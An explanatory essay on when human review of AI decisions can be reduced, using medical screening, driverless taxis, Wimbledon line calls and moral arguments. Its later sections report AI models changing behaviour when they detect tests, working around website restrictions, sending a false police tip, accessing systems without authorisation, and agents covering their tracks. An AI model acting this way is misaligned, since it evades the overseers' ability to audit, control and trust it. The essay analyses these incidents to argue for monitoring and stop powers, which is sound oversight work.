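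| Sensitivity (share of disease found) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of healthy people cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system's true sensitivity could be slightly below the target, but the target was a public, numerical standard that the system could have failed to meet. Utah's agreement with Doctronic includes no comparable standard.

Only the AI's negative results go without human review, because a specialist examines everyone it refers. If 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease, the AI refers 171 to a specialist, who finds that 84 of them are healthy. It tells the other 829 to come back in a year, although about 13 of them have the disease. The risk of removing the doctor falls entirely on these 13 people, about 1.5% of those the AI clears. The disease usually progresses slowly, so most of them have a second chance to be diagnosed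 at the next year's test.

An AI examination that misses 13 in 100 cases of diabetic eye disease can still find more disease than referral to a careful specialist, because many patients never see one. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which researchers offered 164 young people with diabetes either an AI examination during a normal clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group had the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. If disease is equally common among those who attend and those who don't, referral would find only 22% of the disease even if the eye doctor missed nothing, while the AI would find about 87%. The gain shrinks later, since only 64% of the young people with an abnormal AI result saw a specialist.

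The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association also holds that developers of autonomous systems should bear this liability. A family doctor who can't read retinal photographs would be unlikely to use the system if the doctor were liable for its diagnoses.

Permission for AI to screen eyes without a doctor did not lead to rapid use. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched a large American claims database and found about 15,000 claims for autonomous eye screening up to June 2023, five years after the authorisation. The database doesn't cover every patient and the billing code dates only from 2021, but use was clearly still small compared with the 38 million or so Americans who have diabetes.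 Even when no specialist is needed, a practice still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and get paid for the test.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, removed the human monitor who sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, first in parts of Phoenix and later in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. When one of its cars can't interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question to a remote human assistant, who can answer or suggest a path. The car still controls its own driving and can reject the suggestion.

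Before Waymo could remove the human drivers from its cars, California required it to certify that the cars were safe for the roads and conditions in which they would operate, provide a communication link to a remote operator, and prove that it could pay $5 million in damages. No regulator set a crash rate that Waymo had to reach. The best evidence on safety came after the drivers had been removed. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 2 crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, compared with about 13 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 85% (plausible range 39% to 99%).

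By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven about 170 million miles without anyone at the wheel and, by its own figures, had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The researchers work for Waymo, but they use crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the work. The choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the comparison is with average drivers, including drunk and speeding ones. A sober, careful taxi driver would be harder to beat. The data also reveal little about deaths, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, and human drivers would therefore be expected to have only about two over the distance Waymo drove.

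A company's liability is clearer for driverless cars than for most AI work, because there is no driver to blame. But until July 2026, Californian police had no proper way to cite a driverless car for a traffic violation. They can now send a notice of the violation to the manufacturer.

The arrangement depends on cars rarely needing help at the same time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any moment for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each car sent a question every two hours and each answer took 30 seconds, an assistant would have about 11 minutes of work an hour. If something made every car send a question every five minutes, the same assistant would have more than four hours of work an hour.

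On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars also asked for confirmation, and human assistants couldn't keep up with the requests. Cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. It later changed the software so that cars would need less confirmation during power cuts. A firm that replaces review with help on request therefore has to plan for the hour with the most requests, and an average of 11 minutes' work is little help in estimating that peak.

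### Line calls at Wimbledon

Line judges called balls in or out at Wimbledon for 147 years. In 2025, the All England Club, which runs the tournament, replaced about 300 line judges with an electronic system from Hawk-Eye. Cameras track the ball, and a recorded voice calls "out" or "fault". The club had tested the system during the 2024 tournament and judged it "sufficiently robust", but published no standard for passing the test. There was already good evidence that electronic calling worked, because other big tournaments, including the Australian Open and the US Open, had used it for several years. Wimbledon kept its chair umpires, and about 80 former line judges stayed on as assistants.

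On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball clearly long and the electronic line-calling system made no call. The umpire stopped the point and, after a delay, ordered the players to replay it because the system had not tracked the ball. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the match.

The club found that an operator had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of one side of the court, and that it stayed off for a whole game. The system missed three calls in that time. The umpire made the first two himself, without knowing that anything was wrong.

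The tracking may have been as accurate as ever. The failure went unnoticed because silence normally means that the ball was in, so a failed system and a working one produce the same output for most shots. Only a ball that is obviously out reveals the difference. An umpire who had heard correct calls all week had little reason to suspect that the silence meant a failure. This is the kind of error of omission that automation bias produces, although nobody had given the umpire a way to tell that the system had failed.

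Under the rules, if the system fails, the umpire makes the call, and if the umpire can't, the players replay the point. But the umpire can't reliably take over without knowing that the system is off. The club apologised to both players and removed the operators' ability to switch off tracking by hand. Two days later, the system called a fault in the middle of a rally because it had not registered the start of the point. The club kept the system and did not bring back the line judges.

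### When people came back

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, brought back human drivers after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Not recognising that she was underneath, the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Regulators said that Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The company then stopped driverless service nationwide. It returned to the roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel, who at first drove the cars themselves and later supervised them. That November, Cruise admitted to filing a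 false report about the crash, and in December General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

Regulators lost confidence in Cruise's account of its errors, which is most of the evidence they have when nobody is in the car. A single crash probably did not show that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers overall. Cruise was able to restore human monitors mainly because it still employed people who could do the job.

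In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, admitted that it had assessed the roles wrongly and let the staff keep their jobs. It had counted the calls the bot took but misjudged how many would still need a person. The case is more about who does the work than who reviews it, but an office could make the same mistake when deciding how many reviewers it needs.

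### Which conditions mattered

Five conditions might explain why review ended in some of these cases. The table shows how far each case met them.

| | Prescriptions | Eye screening | Taxis | Line calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of inputs | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quick feedback on errors | No | No | Yes, for crashes | Yes, if someone sees the ball |
| Errors reversible | Sometimes | Often, if caught next year | No, for crashes | Mostly |
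| Fallback | Doctor | Specialist | Remote assistant | Umpire |
| Clear bearer of liability | Disputed | Developer | Operator | Organiser |
| Review of each decision ended | Planned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether errors can be reversed explains the least about where human review has been reduced or removed. A wrong line call in tennis loses a point and a wrong turn by a taxi can kill someone, yet both tasks are now done without people. A narrow range of inputs doesn't seem necessary either, since driving on city streets is about as unpredictable as any work. But a narrow range does mean that a convincing test needs much less data. The FDA could judge AI eye screening from 900 patients, while the case for driverless taxis took tens of millions of miles of driving.

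Quick feedback matters, but a good trial can replace it. A practice may not learn for years that the AI missed a patient's eye disease. The trial did not have to wait, because the reading centre established the right answer for each patient at the time. Harm from a wrong prescription renewal may also take months to appear, but nobody has run a trial of renewals with an independent standard. That is a better reason for keeping doctors in stage one than the headlines about robot prescribers. Breast screening is in between. It has strong trials of AI support, but in the largest of them at least one radiologist still read every scan.

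Of the four cases, Utah is the only one where liability is in dispute, and the only one where doctors still had to approve each decision when the state last described the arrangement. But the cases differ in too many other ways to show that clear liability led to less human review. For example, the Utah pilot is also the newest.

Cost probably explains more than any of the five. A self-driving taxi with a safety driver saves nothing on drivers. At an assumed $120 an hour, Doctronic's $4 fee for a prescription renewal buys two minutes of a doctor's time, so the service can hardly pay for itself if a doctor examines every case properly. Companies push hardest to end review where it would use up the whole saving, and they push just as hard when the evidence is poor.

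A fallback is the only condition that every case meets, but in two cases the fallback failed. At Wimbledon the umpire didn't know he was needed, and in San Francisco the remote assistants knew but couldn't keep up. Both failures had little to do with the error rate that an audit of individual decisions would measure. An electricity office whose staff no longer approve refunds would need an alarm for when the agent stops responding as well as for when it does something odd, and enough trained clerks to take over on the morning after a storm. It could test whether it has enough clerks by switching the agent off for an hour without warning.

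## Reasons for human review that do not depend on the error rate

Suppose the electricity office's AI also decides which households to cut off for unpaid bills. It gets 1 in every 1,000 decisions wrong, compared with 10 when people made them. A clerk who reviewed every decision would find very little to correct, but some people would still object to leaving the AI to decide alone. They may think a person ought to make such decisions, or doubt that the measured error rate will hold.

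### Moral limits to automation

Susskind distinguishes between what people prefer and what they think is right. Many people would rather watch humans play chess than watch stronger computers, and a customer in debt may prefer to talk to someone who can feel sympathy. But tastes change, and if machines became much better than doctors, few people would still insist on a human one. A moral limit is a stronger claim because it means that a person ought to do the task even if customers were happy for a machine to do it.

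Some of the writers Susskind draws on hold the view, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, that only rational beings such as people can exercise moral judgement and a machine can only copy it. Deciding whether to cut off a family that stopped paying after a funeral calls for this kind of judgement. But people can exercise much of it in advance by writing rules for the AI to apply, such as never cutting off a home with a baby in winter. The argument then supports human decisions mainly in cases the rule-makers did not foresee, although somebody still has to notice those cases.

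Others argue that only a person can be held morally responsible. A family left without heating can blame a clerk, who can feel guilty and apologise. This is a good reason to put a person in charge, but that person need not review every decision. The manager who chose the AI and set its rules can be responsible for what it does. Making a clerk approve 500 decisions a day would only make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who is blamed for the failures of a system they have little control over.

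The philosopher John Tasioulas describes a kind of solidarity in being judged by another human, because both people have a rational nature and can use it. The argument is most convincing for criminal sentencing, where a judge decides what another person deserves, and weaker for an unpaid bill. Of the three arguments, it gives the clearest support for a human decision in every case. It also demands the most of the person deciding, who must consider the case themselves. If a clerk approves a disconnection without reading the file, the AI has made the decision.

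### Which moral reasons survive better AI

Susskind asks whether these reasons depend on outcomes. If someone wants human judges partly because they make fewer terrible mistakes, that reason weakens as AI improves. The belief that people ought to be judged by people, whatever the results, would still apply however much AI improved, but Susskind expects even those who hold it to find it harder to maintain as the machines' results get better.

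He also argues that a reason based partly on outcomes must eventually give way, because at some level of progress the machine's results will outweigh everything else. This isn't necessarily true of decisions like disconnections. A person who cares about both process and outcomes should keep the human decision as long as

value of a human decision > (people's error rate − AI's error rate) × harm per error + extra cost of using a person

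The AI's error rate can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to how much accuracy the office can lose by keeping people. Suppose a wrong disconnection does $500 of harm, people are wrong once in 100 decisions, and a human decision costs $5 more than the AI's. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, keeping people costs an extra $9.50 per household, including the harm from their additional errors. If the AI is perfect, it costs an extra $10. Someone who thinks a human decision is worth $20 could therefore keep it however accurate the AI became, but someone who thinks it is worth $7 should already have given it up.

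Assigning a value to being judged by a person is artificial, but it shows a real limit to Susskind's argument. The argument works better for tasks where AI could achieve something no person can, such as curing a disease, because the possible gain is much larger than the harm caused by the mistakes people make now.

### Contesting a decision

A household that receives a disconnection notice has an interest in challenging it, even if the AI is nearly always right. To do so, the household must be able to learn the reasons, add facts (for example, that the meter belongs to the flat next door), and reach someone who can change the decision. European data protection law already requires this for some automated decisions.

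Tasioulas also suggests that a human decision is easier to explain. Susskind replies that machines may become better than people at explaining decisions. A doctor asked to justify a diagnosis may start with the textbook but, when pressed, fall back on judgement or intuition. With an AI, the office can also run the same case again without one missed payment and see whether the decision changes. This wouldn't work with a clerk, who would remember the first answer. The test is useful because both people and machines can give a clear explanation that isn't the real reason for their decision.

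A customer who contests a decision needs a person with the power to change the outcome, and sometimes the rule. A good explanation may not be enough, because the customer may accept every fact and still argue that the rule is unfair. An AI told to apply the rule can explain it well but has no authority to change it.

That person doesn't have to read every decision in advance. If 50 of 1,000 households appeal, staff review 50 cases. But people who are ill or can't read the notice may be the least likely to appeal. The office could reduce the harm by keeping the power on until an appeal is settled, and by having staff phone households that don't respond.

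### Human control of military force

The moral arguments carry most weight when a decision could kill someone. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

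Without a text, it is unclear what "involved" means. An officer could approve each target, approve a mission in which the AI chooses the targets, or write the rules months earlier. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on something narrower, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. A national leader could make that single decision personally, but a war could require thousands of military decisions a day.

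Susskind's test separates the usual arguments for human control of weapons by whether they depend on the AI's error rate. One argument is that an AI might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. This argument weakens as AI gets better at telling them apart, and it would favour the AI if tired soldiers made the mistake more often. The argument that no machine should decide to kill a person does not weaken as the AI becomes more accurate.

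A third concern, escalation, is about outcomes but does not depend on the error rate. Two countries' systems could each respond to the other exactly as their commanders had instructed, and together turn a border incident into a war before any leader had heard about it. More accurate systems wouldn't prevent this, because neither system would have made a mistake. Leaders would need a way to halt the exchange and enough time to use it.

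Human approval of every shot is sometimes impractical. Guns that defend ships against missiles have been able to fire automatically for decades, because a missile can arrive before an operator has approved the shot. The crew decides when to turn the system on and can turn it off. Competition also gives countries a reason to drop human approval, since a country that waits for it may lose to one that doesn't. If rival countries promise to require approval, neither can easily check that the other is complying, because a strike that a person approved can look the same from outside as one that nobody approved.

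### When clean audits are not enough

Everything so far assumes that the office knows its AI's error rate. Clean audits put an upper limit on that rate only if the unaudited work resembles the audited work. That resemblance fails if the AI pursues something other than its task, such as a high score, and does the task well only when doing so serves that goal. It also fails if the AI acts differently when it isn't being observed. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for behaviour that departs from what developers intended. A misaligned AI could pass hundreds of audits and then fail badly in a situation they didn't cover.

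If the office tests the AI on invented cases before launch, the AI may detect the test. Auditing a random sample of real decisions after the AI has made them avoids this problem, because the AI can't predict which ones an auditor will read. The sample fairly represents the period it covers, but it provides little evidence about situations that haven't arisen yet.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists models' ability to recognise when they are being tested among the limitations of its assessment. The company found that in some scenarios its models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It also acknowledged that models might do this more often than its researchers can detect.

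### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. The models submitted forms they should not have, ran commands on a university's server and reached data available only for a fee.

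Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip ten weeks later, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes the company as saying that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact".

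These incidents show that ordinary audits can miss harm an agent does while working, because an error rate measures only the finished work. At the university, Claude was trying to complete some calculations. An auditor who checked only the answer might have found nothing wrong, because the problem was how Claude had obtained it. The incidents are weak evidence that Claude had aims of its own, and Anthropic thinks Haiku was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

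More serious incidents came earlier in the year, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said the incidents were best understood as the result of this misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that the company later retreated from that position. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

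These failures were also very rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of the four incidents happened in January but was not discovered until August. A random sample of a few thousand transcripts (records of what a model did) would almost certainly have missed all four. Anthropic could search all 481 million transcripts only because it used software to read them.

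The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. This is worrying for auditors, who need accurate records of what an AI did and therefore records that it can't alter.

### How likely are such failures?

Researchers disagree about whether AI failures will mostly be accidents or the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a paper in which Anthropic researchers measured how consistent models' answers were over many attempts at the same problem. The models' failures became less consistent as tasks got harder, so the researchers expect failures to be more like industrial accidents. That would help auditors, because accidents also happen under observation.

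Kinne objects, fairly, that the method needs known right answers and so can't show how models behave in open-ended work. Even if most failures are scattered, a few consistent ones could do more damage, and a clean audit is poor evidence that there are none.

METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic had previously rated the risk "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently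 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto it, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The reasoning still matters for human oversight because it gives a reason to check an AI's work that, unlike most, gets stronger as the AI improves. A more capable AI is less constrained by the limited ability that had served as a safeguard.

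But it is a poor reason for a clerk to read every letter. METR was assessing catastrophic risks, and the electricity office's letters are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A clerk who reads only the letters also wouldn't see what the agent did while preparing them. Limiting what the agent can access and automatically monitoring its actions would help more. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic concluded that alignment training might not be enough without such measures, and it cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations.

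### Review and the power to stop

Keeping the power to stop a system takes much less work than reviewing its outputs, because one person can halt it no matter how many decisions it makes. An office can therefore stop reviewing routine decisions without losing the ability to intervene.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, concentrates on this ability. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must also do only the work they have permission to do, and stop when that permission expires. Users and the organisations that deploy the models can't override these rules. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model must fail a task if it can't finish it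 without breaking the code. This is the opposite of the persistence that Anthropic found. The rules don't require a person to read each output.

Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done, as one of the draft's test scenarios illustrates. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a model that has to stop a file transfer without reversing the steps it has already completed. A person can then decide what to do next, but some files have already moved. Similarly, a stop button could not have recalled the tip to the Philadelphia police. Actions that nobody can undo may need approval in advance, even if someone can stop the system at any moment.

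In another scenario, the model must refuse to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Here the draft leaves the decision itself to a person, not just the power to stop, as the moral arguments would require.

Microsoft has not trained its current models on the draft, and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training a model to accept shutdown is sensible, but a misaligned model might not behave as its developers trained it to. The office therefore also needs a way to stop the AI that works even if the AI does not comply, such as cutting off its access to customer accounts and payments.

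The reasons in this table differ in which kind of oversight they support.

| Reason | Review of each output | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only people exercise moral judgement | Where the rules leave a moral choice open | Not enough for those choices |
| Only people can be responsible | Only if the reviewer has real control | Yes, for whoever runs the system |
| People should be judged by people | Yes, and the person must really decide | Not enough |
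| People should be able to contest decisions | When someone appeals | Yes, if it includes reversing a decision |
| Armed conflict could escalate | Often too slow | Yes |
| The AI may be misaligned | For actions nobody can undo | Yes, with monitoring |

Hardly any of these reasons supports having a person review a routine $12 refund before it is paid. Customers have no moral claim to have a person calculate the amount, and they can appeal if they disagree with it. Disconnecting a household is different, because a night without heating can't be undone and deciding how much hardship is too much may require moral judgement. The office could reasonably let the AI pay refunds without review and still require a person to decide every disconnection, even if the AI made fewer mistakes than a person at both tasks.
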